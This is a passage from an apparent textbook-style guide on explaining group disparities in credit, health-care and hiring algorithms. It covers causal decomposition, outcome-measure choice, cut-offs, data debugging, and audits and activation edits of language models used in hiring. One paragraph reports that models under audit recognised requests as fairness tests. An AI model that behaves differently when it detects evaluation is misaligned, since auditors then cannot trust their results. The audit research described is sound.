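Two of the five points that seemed to arise through housing discrimination are due to age. This reduces the indirect contribution from 3 to 1, and the spurious contribution is 5.

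Sensitivity analysis runs this calculation backwards. For the indirect contribution to disappear, age would have to account for 3 points. If the effect of age were 0.2 points per year, that would take an age difference of 15 years, and the expert and the court can ask whether so large a difference is plausible. The expert can instead give bounds, which Plečko and Bareinboim recommend for relaxing the assumption that there are no hidden confounders. If the age difference were between zero and ten years, with the same effect per year, the indirect contribution would be between 1 and 3 points. Bounds may be too wide to decide a case, but they show how much the answer depends on the assumption.

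Missing confounders don't affect the direct contribution to the credit score, which is zero because the formula doesn't use group membership.

### Whether race or sex can be a cause

To calculate Y(A, A) for a member of B, we have to ask what their score would have been if they had belonged to A. Some scholars doubt that this question has a clear meaning. The statistician Paul Holland used the slogan "no causation without manipulation" and argued that race should not count as a cause. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that we would first have to say what belonging to a race or sex consists of. Traag and Waltman ask, for example, whether a woman's clothes, hairstyle and jewellery should change when we imagine her as a man.

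In 2020 the philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied this argument to causal diagrams in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* An arrow from sex to the choice of department implies that sex is separate from its social consequences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex is a social category, and that patterns such as women's choice of department partly make up what it means to be a woman in a given society. If they are right, the arrow is a mistake, because a category doesn't cause the things that constitute it. It would then make little sense to divide the Berkeley gap into direct and indirect effects of sex.

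Pearl replies to Holland that we can reason about hypothetical changes that nobody could carry out. That answers the point about manipulation, but leaves open what exactly is supposed to change. Traag and Waltman note that the same problem arises with less controversial variables. For example, it is hard to imagine an academic paper becoming more interdisciplinary without also changing its topic or style. They admit that they have no definitive answer, but don't think this should stop researchers from studying racial or gender bias.

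Another reply is to treat *perceived* group membership as the cause, since experimenters can change what a decision-maker perceives. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names. The résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls than those with black-sounding names. This comparison doesn't require imagining a change in an applicant's race. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such experiments can reveal discrimination, but argues that we can recognise it only because we already understand what race means socially and why the treatment is wrong.

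This approach works best for measuring how a person's group directly affects a decision-maker who can see or guess it. It would find no effect on the credit score, because the formula doesn't use names. But researchers could send enquiries to landlords under names typical of A and B. If landlords turned away more of the enquirers with B's names, that would support the claim that part of the gap comes from housing discrimination, though it wouldn't show that this part was five points.

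An analyst can also ask what would happen if other people's conduct changed, rather than anyone's race. If landlords stopped discriminating and nothing else changed, members of B would eventually stay five years longer at their addresses, and the six-point gap would shrink to one point. This estimate still depends on the assumptions about confounders, but not on whether race itself is a cause. Asking about conduct also places responsibility with the landlords, which fits Traag and Waltman's point that the people who make a biased decision are accountable for it, even when we describe the applicant's race as the cause.

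## Tracing the gap to data, design choices and society

Discrimination by landlords against members of group B lowers those members' credit scores only because the lender chose to count years at address. The lender also decided what to record as a good loan, which past borrowers to train the model on and how high a score an applicant needs. Each of these decisions can widen or narrow the gap, but dividing the gap among inputs or causal routes doesn't show how much each decision matters. To find out, an investigator has to retrace how the model was made.

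### Four sources of a gap in scores

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, divide a gap in average scores into one part that exists before anyone builds a model and three parts that come from building it. Let x describe everything about an applicant, including facts that no lender has recorded. A share p(x) of the advantaged group and a share q(x) of the disadvantaged group fit that description. For any quantity v, the advantaged group's average lead is

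D(v) = Σ [ p(x) − q(x) ] × v(x)

Four quantities matter for a credit score:

- f is what the lender really wants to know, such as the applicant's ability to repay.
- g is the outcome that the lender records and predicts instead.
- h(r) is the ideal prediction of g from r, the limited set of inputs that the lender uses.
- t(r) is the score that the lender actually gets by training a model on limited data.

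The gap in scores is then

D(t(r)) = D(f) + [ D(g) − D(f) ] + [ D(h(r)) − D(g) ] + [ D(t(r)) − D(h(r)) ]

Everything on the right cancels except D(t(r)), so the identity holds for any model. Kleinberg and colleagues call the first term structural disadvantage. The other three terms are the effects of the choice of outcome measure, the choice of inputs and the training procedure.

Suppose members of A are better able to repay, by an average of 2 points on the scale of the invented score. The lender counts a past loan as good only if every payment arrived on time. Members of B move more often, so more of their bills go to an old address, and they more often pay late even when they repay in full. As a result, A is 5 points ahead on the lender's measure.

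The lender predicts this outcome from only three inputs. It doesn't collect rent records, which would show that many people who move often still pay reliably. The ideal formula for those three inputs would give 1.125 points for each year at an address, which would put A ahead by 9 − 2 = 7 points. But the training procedure shrinks that weight to 1, which reduces the gap to 6 points. Many training procedures shrink weights to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its data.

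| Quantity (invented figures) | A's lead | Change | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to repay | 2 | 2 | Structural disadvantage |
| Payments on time | 5 | +3 | Outcome measure |
| Ideal prediction from three inputs | 7 | +2 | Inputs |
| Actual score | 6 | −1 | Training procedure |

The gap is 2 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 6 points. A difference in ability to repay accounts for only two of those points, so the lender can't say that its score merely reflects that difference.

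The arithmetic is easy, but f is usually unknown. A lender can see whether its borrowers paid on time, but not how able they were to repay, and it has no repayment data for the applicants it refused. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. They imagine a manager who feels threatened by competent women, so he hires only women who interviewed badly. A model trained on the women he hired will underestimate other women with the same qualifications on paper, and the firm can't detect the mistake from its own records.

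The size of each part also depends on the order of the steps. The outcome measure's contribution of three points is measured before the lender has chosen any inputs. If the lender switched to full repayment as its outcome and retrained the model on the same three inputs, the gap might fall by more or less than three points. A claimant who wants to know how the lender's choice of outcome affected the gap should therefore ask for the retrained model.

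### Comparing a developer's choices with the alternatives

Kleinberg and colleagues propose asking, for example, how large the disparity would be if the firm had predicted another outcome for which it has data, whether other firms in the industry collect the same inputs, and how the training sample compares with all the firm's past applicants. An unusual choice doesn't prove discrimination, but it calls for an explanation from the firm.

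The choices in their examples can look ordinary. A data-entry firm might measure output by hours at work, which could disadvantage women with more duties at home. An employer might look up rankings of four-year colleges but not of two-year colleges, which black students attend at higher rates. Or it might record where applicants went to high school but not how well they did there, so its model can't identify good students who attended poor schools.

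Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination by algorithms is easier to prove than discrimination by people. A manager may not know why he preferred one candidate, but a developer has to specify the outcome to predict before training a model. If a firm says it predicts punctuality because it values punctuality most, a claimant can check whether years of performance reviews and promotions favored punctual employees. Auditors with the same data can also train their own model. If theirs predicts the chosen outcome much better, the firm may have trained its model carelessly or tampered with it.

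The argument depends on access to a model's training data and other components, which Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require firms to store for examination. Without these records, an outsider may find a model's decisions no easier to explain than a human manager's.

### A health-care program that predicted costs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care, such as support from dedicated nurses. They had unusually good access to it. By industry estimates, programs of this type assess about 200 million people a year. The researchers did not name the program or its developer, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

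The study covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for extra care if their risk scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

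To see how this affected access to the scheme, the researchers simulated a fairer allocation. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of automatically identified patients who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program did not use race as an input. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's costs in the following year, and black and white patients with similar scores did go on to cost about the same. In the top 5% of scores, for example, black patients cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of costs underestimated how ill black patients were.

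A comparison of average scores would not have revealed the problem. Black patients scored slightly higher on average than white patients (52nd percentile against 50th), but their scores should have been higher still, because they had 58% more active chronic conditions (1.9 against 1.2). Their costs were only 12% higher, so in terms of the four-part identity, the choice of outcome offset much of a real difference in need.

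Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs. Poorer patients find it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, even when insured. Many black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. In one trial, black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a black doctor.

The best evidence that the outcome measure mattered comes from an experiment. The researchers trained three models in the same way, without race as an input, but to predict different outcomes. Among patients at or above the 97th percentile, 14.1% were black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% were black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. Those it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those the cost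 model selected.

This is stronger evidence than a breakdown of the score by input. The outcome isn't an input, so a breakdown could not have identified it as the source. The breakdown would probably have pointed to patients' past costs instead, and removing those from the inputs would still have left a model trained to predict future costs.

The doctors' judgement did not solve the problem either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of risk would have raised the share to 26.9%.

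Two facts help explain why the developer chose to predict costs. The extra-care scheme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used programs by how well they predicted costs. Neither fact shows that costs were a good measure of who needed care.

### What a cut-off adds

The four-part identity explains average scores, but most people care about the decisions based on them. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company whose managers used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. The company trains a model on these decisions, with sex as the only input. The model correctly predicts a 49% chance of being hired for every woman and a 51% chance for every man. The company then hires everyone whose predicted chance is at least one half, so it hires all the men and none of the women, and the gap grows from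 2 percentage points to 100.

This can happen without anyone making a mistake. If the aim is to predict the managers' decisions correctly as often as possible, the best rule is a cut-off at one half, which is right 51% of the time. If the company instead held a lottery in which each applicant's chance equalled their score, the gap would stay at 2 points and the decisions would match the managers' 50.02% of the time. The cut-off therefore adds 98 points to the gap while raising accuracy by less than one point.

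Plecko and Bareinboim measure the effect of a cut-off with what they call the margin complement:

margin complement = decision − score

The decision is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the score is a probability. The margin complement is the decision minus the score, which is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. Adding the difference of 0.98 to the original 0.02 difference in scores gives the full gap of 1 in decisions.

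Suppose that a score of 68 in the invented credit example means a 68% chance of repaying on time. The average chance is then six percentage points higher in group A, wherever the lender sets its cut-off. The table assumes that scores follow bell-shaped distributions.

| Cut-off (invented) | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in approvals | Gap in scores | Added by the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
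| 40 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.7 | 6 | −5.3 |
| 50 | 97.5% | 90.5% | 7.0 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 65 | 62.8% | 37.2% | 25.6 | 6 | 19.6 |

A cut-off adds most to the gap in approvals when it falls where many applicants' scores lie, because a small shift in scores then moves many people across it. A very low cut-off almost eliminates the gap. A cut-off of about 49, between these two, would leave the gap at six.

Plecko and Bareinboim also split the margin complement into direct, indirect and spurious effects, which lets them extend their earlier test of business necessity. That test lets a permitted route affect the score only as much as it affects the real outcome. Routes that aren't permitted may have no effect through the cut-off either. For permitted routes, Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish two standards:

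- Under weak business necessity, the cut-off may add nothing to the route's effect.
- Under strong business necessity, the cut-off may add any amount.

These standards are proposals for regulators, and American courts have not traditionally divided business necessity in this way. The distinction is still useful because a lender might be able to justify a six-point difference in predicted repayment without justifying a 25.6-point difference in approvals. It would need a separate reason for setting the cut-off at 65, such as the losses it would make on riskier loans.

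Weak business necessity would be hard to satisfy in practice. A single cut-off leaves the gap unchanged only by coincidence, as the cut-off of 49 does in the example. A lottery would satisfy it, but few lenders would want to refuse a safe applicant by chance. Separate cut-offs for the two groups could also work, but the lender would then be using group membership directly, which could lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

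### Finding the training data responsible

Part of a gap may come from particular records in the training data. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, built a system called Gopher to find them. It looks for groups of records whose removal would most reduce the gap, and describes each group in a short phrase such as "women aged 45 or over". Gopher measures a group's responsibility as

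responsibility = (original gap − gap after retraining without the group) / original gap

A responsibility of 0.5 means that removing the records would halve the gap. A negative value means that removing them would widen it.

Gopher uses an approximation called an influence function to estimate how the model's parameters would change, because retraining the model for every possible group of records would take far too long. Gopher starts with broad groups, keeps the influential ones and divides them further.

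Pradhan and colleagues applied Gopher to a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers, in which a model rated older people as better credit risks. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the training data, but removing them reduced the gap between age groups by 55.2%. Removing men aged 45 or over who had duly repaid all their loans, another 6.25% of the data, reduced it by 35.8%. Removing a third group reduced it by 14.8%. Gopher tests each group separately, so these reductions aren't shares of the gap and add up to more than 100%.

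The dataset labelled most of the older customers in these groups as good risks, and those labels may have been right. If so, removing the records would narrow the gap by taking accurate information out of the training data. Responsibility in Gopher's sense identifies which records to investigate, but someone still has to check whether they are errors.

Sometimes that check finds a real fault. In the census income data that Begley and colleagues also used, the incomes listed for married people are household incomes, and most of the married people are men. A model therefore learns to associate married men with high incomes that they may not have earned alone. Removing all married people, about 47% of the records, nearly eliminates the gap between men and women. But Gopher doesn't list married people among its main explanations, because it favours small groups with a large effect.

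Gopher can also suggest changing records instead of deleting them. In the German data, recording the older women as men in the younger age group reduced the gap by 42%. Such changes are useful for testing what the model has learnt, but a lender could hardly defend training on falsified records.

Its approximations worked well for simple models, but for neural networks they greatly underestimated the effect of removing a group. On the census data with a small neural network, the three best explanations reduced the gap by only 12%, 11% and 6%. For a large model, an expert should retrain without the suspect records before giving evidence about them.

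### Whether more data or better inputs would help

Some models are less accurate for one group than for another. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, explain such gaps by dividing each group's error rate into three parts:

error rate = noise + bias + variance

If we train the same kind of model many times on different random samples, we can find the prediction that most of these models make for each applicant. Bias, in this technical sense, measures how often that majority prediction differs from the best possible one. Variance comes from individual models that differ from the majority because of chance in their training samples. When the majority is wrong, these differences reduce the error, so they are subtracted. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible predictions, because the inputs don't contain enough information.

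The remedy depends on which part of the error differs between the groups. Suppose a lender's model wrongly predicts repayment for 12% of people in group A and 20% of people in group B.

| Part of the error rate (invented) | Group A | Group B | Excess in B | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8% | 9% | 1 | More informative inputs |
| Bias | 2% | 3% | 1 | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 2% | 8% | 6 | More records from B |
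| Total | 12% | 20% | 8 | |

Most of the difference comes from variance, perhaps because the lender has only 1,000 past borrowers from B. Chen and colleagues predict the benefit of more data with a learning curve:

error rate = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of records, δ is the error that no amount of data would remove, and α and β are constants fitted to results on smaller samples. For group B, δ is 12%. If β is 0.5, four times as many records would halve the remaining 8 points of its error. B's error rate would fall to 16%, and the difference between the groups would fall from 8 points to 4.

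If noise had caused most of the difference, the extra records would hardly have helped. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, equalising the error rates requires either new information or deliberately added bias or variance. Many methods for making models fairer add bias or variance, which worsens the predictions for the better-served group. In medicine, Chen and colleagues would prefer paying for better data.

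Investigators can estimate variance by retraining the model on random samples of their data. Noise and bias are much harder to separate when there are many inputs, because nobody knows what the best possible model would predict. But the noise cancels when investigators compare two models on the same data, so they can still tell which model's bias differs more between the groups.

*Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) suggests that the same three parts might explain other measures, including differences in selection rates. Those differences are harder to explain this way, since a perfectly accurate model can still select the groups at different rates.

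Chen and colleagues also treat the recorded outcome as correct, deliberately leaving aside historical bias in the records. Their method therefore couldn't have found the main fault in the health-care program, which predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. Investigators should check whether the outcome is the right one before measuring how accurately the model predicts it.

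### Social structures as explanations

Once an investigator has found that a program predicts costs, the next question is why equally ill patients cost different amounts. Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that an adequate answer sometimes has to describe the society around the model. They call such an answer a socio-structural explanation. They define social structures as relatively stable arrangements, such as institutions, laws, customs and the distribution of resources, that limit what people can do.

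In an example borrowed from Garfinkel, a teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. Her original and thoughtful exam doesn't fully explain the grade, because several students could have written exams like that and only one could get an A. The explanation has to include both the grading rule and that her exam was the best. The health-care program had a similar rule. Only 3% of patients could be at or above the 97th percentile, so whether a patient automatically qualified also depended on everyone else's scores.

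Smart and Kasirzadeh also follow the philosopher Sally Haslanger in comparing three explanations of why women earn less than men. The first is the claim that women are biologically less suited to well-paid work. The second is that more women choose to put children before a career. The third is structural. Even if more women do make this choice, pay, childcare and what people expect of mothers may explain why it disadvantages women more than men.

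In their view, the health-care program discriminated because its developer treated spending as a measure of need in a system that had long given black patients less access to care. Saying only that the program predicted costs would not explain why an outcome that looked neutral was harmful. The fuller explanation also gives developers reason to be wary of other outcomes that depend on access, such as visits to a specialist.

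The proposed remedies are less far-reaching than the explanation. For the hypothetical hiring model, which penalises career breaks, they include limiting the credit for continuous experience, adding an input that values varied careers, adding 500 profiles of successful executives who took breaks, and having people review candidates whom the model marks down for breaks. The company could do all of these, and they might well narrow the gap in its scores, but they would not change who looks after children.

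### Bias made by the system and bias mirrored from society

In *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) use a classification by the mathematician Paola Lopez to try to determine who should act on a bias. If the data systematically misrepresent what they are meant to measure because of a structural inequality, the bias is socio-technical, and the provider of the system can fix it. If the misrepresentation has nothing to do with inequality, as when job-market data from before the pandemic are used, the bias is technical. If the data accurately describe an unjust situation, the bias is societal, and the remedy is mainly political.

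Lopez developed the classification by studying a model that Austria's employment service designed to predict who would find work. The service planned to support people with a medium chance, between 25% and 66%, but not those with a lower or higher one. The model gave women, carers and citizens of countries outside the EU lower chances. If those groups did have lower chances, the bias was societal. The predictions could have helped to show where the labour market was unfair, but under its rule the service could use them to withhold help from the people with the worst prospects.

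Fahimi and colleagues use two invented examples to distinguish socio-technical bias from societal bias. In the first, a hiring model marks down a woman for attending an all-female college because it was trained on records from a mostly male industry. They class this as socio-technical bias, which the company should correct and the applicant could challenge in court. In the second, a bank refuses an applicant partly because she has no property loan, and women have historically owned less property. They class this as societal bias because having such a loan is an accepted sign of financial reliability and the ownership data are accurate.

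The distinction depends heavily on what the data are meant to measure. The health-care program's data described costs accurately, so if the aim was to measure costs, the bias was societal. If the aim was to measure illness, the data misrepresented it and the bias was socio-technical. The developer could therefore attribute the bias to society instead of its program by redescribing the program's aim. Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that "reality" is a contested term and that the boundary isn't always clear.

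The four-part identity makes this easier to handle because it allows a gap to come from both kinds of source. To use it, the investigator must state what the lender ought to measure, and the identity then shows how far each choice departs from that.

| Source (invented figures) | Points | Who could act | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome measure | 3 | Lender | Predict full repayment instead of punctual payment |
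| Inputs | 2 | Lender | Collect rent records |
| Training procedure | −1 | Lender | None needed to narrow the gap |
| Structural disadvantage | 2 | Employers, landlords, government | Change the conditions that make repayment harder |

Being able to act on a disadvantage is different from being legally responsible for it. Kleinberg and colleagues treat reducing structural disadvantage as a separate task from removing the bias that a model adds. But a lender can't dismiss a claim just by showing that its data mirror society, because the claim may hold even if the reason for a group's disadvantage lies outside the lender's control. The bank in the example would still have to justify using property loans if they put women at a disadvantage.

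In some cases, nobody should expect a better model to solve the problem. In a 2020 comment reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give two warning signs. One is that a characteristic such as ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information in the causal diagram. The other is that earlier corrections failed because people changed their behaviour in response. They argue that a technical correction would then only cover up a system that needs fundamental change.

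### When an explanation is too general to test

Social explanations can become so broad that no evidence would count against them. Smart and Kasirzadeh's hiring example contains both a testable explanation and one that is too broad. An auditor can measure whether women have more and longer career breaks and whether the model deducts points for them. But Smart and Kasirzadeh also say that the model disadvantages women by ignoring where candidates live, because family duties limit how far many women can travel to work. That may be true of the labour market, but they don't explain how it lowers a woman's score in a model that doesn't use location.

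An explanation based on a social structure is easier to test when it specifies how that structure produces the difference. In the health-care case, "Black patients receive less care for the same illnesses" predicts lower spending among equally ill patients and perhaps fewer visits to specialists. Obermeyer and colleagues found both. They also found more spending on emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit a lack of earlier treatment. The claim that racism explains the difference in costs is harder to test. Black patients had higher average costs than white patients overall but lower costs at the same level of illness, and an expert could have made that claim about either result.

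Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that socio-structural explanations require sociological expertise and aren't useful in every case. An expert who offers such an explanation should say what data would show it to be wrong. The claim that society disadvantages group B is hard to test because it would fit almost any pattern in the credit scores. A more specific claim, such as that landlords end B's tenancies sooner, can be tested. If it is right, members of B should have shorter stays in rented homes but not in homes they own. If B's homeowners also move five years sooner than A's, the expert needs another explanation.

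## Explaining gaps produced by language models

The invented credit score has three inputs, so we can divide its gap among them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take free text as input instead. An employer, for example, can give one a CV and a job description and ask whether to interview the applicant. There is no fixed list of inputs to divide the gap among, because one CV mentions a chess club and the next doesn't, and two people can describe the same job in different words.

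The employer can't reliably hide a candidate's group by deleting a few details either. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine models on 620 CVs, each written to suggest one of five ethnic and cultural backgrounds. They removed the explicit personal details and made the listed languages identical. The models still identified the intended group from the remaining prose about 76% of the time on average, and every time when the clues were strong.

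Investigators usually start by changing the signal of group membership in a document, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the model's decision changes. If it does, they can look inside the model for whatever carries the signal, alter that, and measure the gap again.

### Pairs of documents that differ in one signal

The first step copies the experiments in which economists sent employers matching résumés under different names. The investigator makes two versions of a CV, one with a name typical of group A and one with a name typical of group B, and submits each to the model separately. Pairs that get the same decision cancel out, which leaves

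effect of the signal = (pairs where only A is accepted − pairs where only B is accepted) / all pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran 24,024 such pairs through each of fourteen models. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the applicant with a distinctively white name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with a distinctively black name in 443. The effect is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. The thirteen later models showed either no significant difference or a difference of up to 3.0 points in favour of black names. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant difference by race or sex.

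Tests like this use short, standard prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether a model that passed would still pass in more realistic conditions. They varied the names and pronouns on 111 IT workers' CVs. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fair hiring. With nothing else added to the prompt, four open-weight models (which anyone can download and inspect) showed racial gaps of 2 points or less.

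Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

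The gaps consistently favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men. Meta's text includes passages about diversity, but the gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out brief reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10%. An auditor who wants to know how an employer's system behaves should therefore test it with the employer's own prompt.

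Gao and colleagues suspect that models favour the groups human employers have more often disadvantaged because of post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a model that has learned from ordinary text to follow instructions and human norms. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested this by comparing ten models with versions that had not been post-trained. Overall, the post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Post-training made the advantages for women and black candidates about five times as large, and the disadvantage for disabled candidates two and a half times as large.

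Part of that increase may only mean that the earlier versions hardly responded to anything in the applications. Post-training also made the weights on qualifications three to five times as large. But a general increase in responsiveness would have enlarged all three group effects by the same factor, which did not happen.

Evidence on current models is more reassuring. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for black and white names differed by only 0.2 points. This is good evidence that names alone make little difference to these models in short prompts. Gaps could still appear when a company adds its own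 instructions, because Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal, and the models in the 2025 study also looked fair until the prompts became more realistic.

A model may also recognise the test. When four copies of one application differed only in the name, the five models ranked them equal every time. Asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of their answers. They also ranked the copies equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. To get round this, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality, and balanced them so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list. Being listed first then had the largest effect they measured, about twice the largest effect of race on the rankings, although the difference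 between the two could be due to chance.

### What a paired test leaves out

A paired test gives both groups the same documents, but real applicants submit different ones. Suppose an employer uses a language model to choose whom to interview, and the model strongly favours CVs that mention an internship.

| CV (invented figures) | Invited with an A name | Invited with a B name | Share of A's applicants | Share of B's applicants |
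|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internship | 60% | 59% | 70% | 50% |
| No internship | 20% | 19% | 30% | 50% |

Changing the name from B to A raises the chance of an interview by 1 point, whichever CVs the investigator uses. But among the real applicants, the model invites

- 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% of group A
- 0.5 × 59% + 0.5 × 19% = 39% of group B

The paired test misses 8 points of the 9-point gap. Those 8 points come from internships, which are 20 percentage points more common in A and raise the chance of an interview by 40 percentage points (0.2 × 40 = 8).

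Both figures are correct, but they bear on different legal claims. The 1-point difference is evidence about whether the model treats otherwise identical applicants differently because of their group, which matters most for disparate treatment. A disparate impact claim would start from the 9-point gap, and the employer would then have to justify favouring internships. If the employer responded with only the paired test, most of that gap would remain unexplained.

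Measuring the larger figure requires real applicants' results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) compares groups' selection rates for each position that people actually applied for. Researchers without such records can try to simulate a realistic applicant pool. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated about 61,000 CVs in which education, experience, names and home states vary with race, sex and age roughly as they do in American population data. They object that most tests insert group signals into CVs at random, which breaks the usual links between group membership and the rest of the CV.

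Eight models scored these CVs for suitability. Yu and colleagues divided the effects of race and sex on the scores into direct effects, indirect effects through qualifications (education and experience), and indirect effects through proxies such as names and addresses. In 6 of 120 tests, only the effect through qualifications was significant. A paired test would have missed these effects because both versions of a CV would have had the same qualifications. In another six, the direct and indirect effects roughly cancelled out, so the total effect was close to zero.

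They also found direct effects in 49 of the 80 tests in which the CV neither stated the applicant's race or sex nor included a photograph. As with the COMPAS ratings, these "direct" effects presumably operate through details that the study's categories for education, experience, names and addresses don't fully capture. Reducing a document to a short list of variables makes the earlier methods usable again, but the results then depend on which variables are chosen.

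Differences in writing style are easy to overlook when explaining a gap. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in names, titles and pronouns, and in the words used to describe the applicant, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The models' average salary estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

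Keita and colleagues then varied the names and the descriptions separately on 300 of the CVs. Where the names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. A test that only swapped names would have missed the part due to descriptions. The size of that part among real applicants depends on how differently men and women describe themselves. The study did not measure this difference, because the researchers chose the descriptions to match stereotypes.

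### Finding and editing the group signal

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, each list has 2,048 numbers, and we can treat it as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. If the average point for CVs with A names differs from the average point for CVs with B names, the direction from one average to the other carries information about the group.

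A language model doesn't necessarily use the information it holds about a person's group when it makes a decision. Causal mediation analysis can test whether it does by measuring indirect effects. Jesse Vig and colleagues introduced the method to the study of gender bias in language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), using parts of the network as the mediators. For example, an investigator can run the model on a CV with a name associated with group A, run it again with a name associated with group B, and copy some of the activations from the first run into the second. Suppose changing the name from B to A raises the chance of an interview by 8 percentage points, and copying those activations alone raises it by 6. Then 6 of the 8 points can pass through that part of the network.

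Instead of copying activations between CVs, Karvonen and Marks moved every CV to the midpoint between the groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is a list of activations, u is the group direction (scaled to length 1), v · u measures how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for A and (1, 2) for B, u would be (1, 0) and b would be 3. The edit would move an applicant at (4.5, 7) to (3, 7), replacing the applicant's position along the group direction with the midpoint and keeping the rest.

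They found the directions for race and sex using short, artificial scenarios rather than CVs, and applied the edit to every word at every layer. In the realistic hiring prompts, every gap in the four open-weight models fell below 2.5 points, and most fell below 1.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, by half a point or less for two of the models, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. It also raised the share of applicants whom Gemma-3 12B accepted in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting bias cannot account for the whole rise, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. The gaps by race and by sex were at most 12 points, so raising everybody to the acceptance rate of the most favoured group would have added no more than about 12 points to the average. The average rose by 13.5 points, so the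 edit must have made the model more lenient in general.

Some edits also fail to carry over to new prompts. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) found that Gemma 2B, one of two small models they studied, favoured white and Asian applicants over black and Latino ones. The disparity in its hiring decisions more than doubled when they told it not to discriminate. They then searched for directions in which swapping two applicants' activations had the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. Averaging the activations across races in those directions reduced Gemma's disparity by 37% to 57%, but the correction could fail if they changed the prompt's format or stated the applicant's race outright. Anyone who relies on such an edit should measure the gap again whenever the prompt changes.

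### What an internal finding adds to a test of outputs

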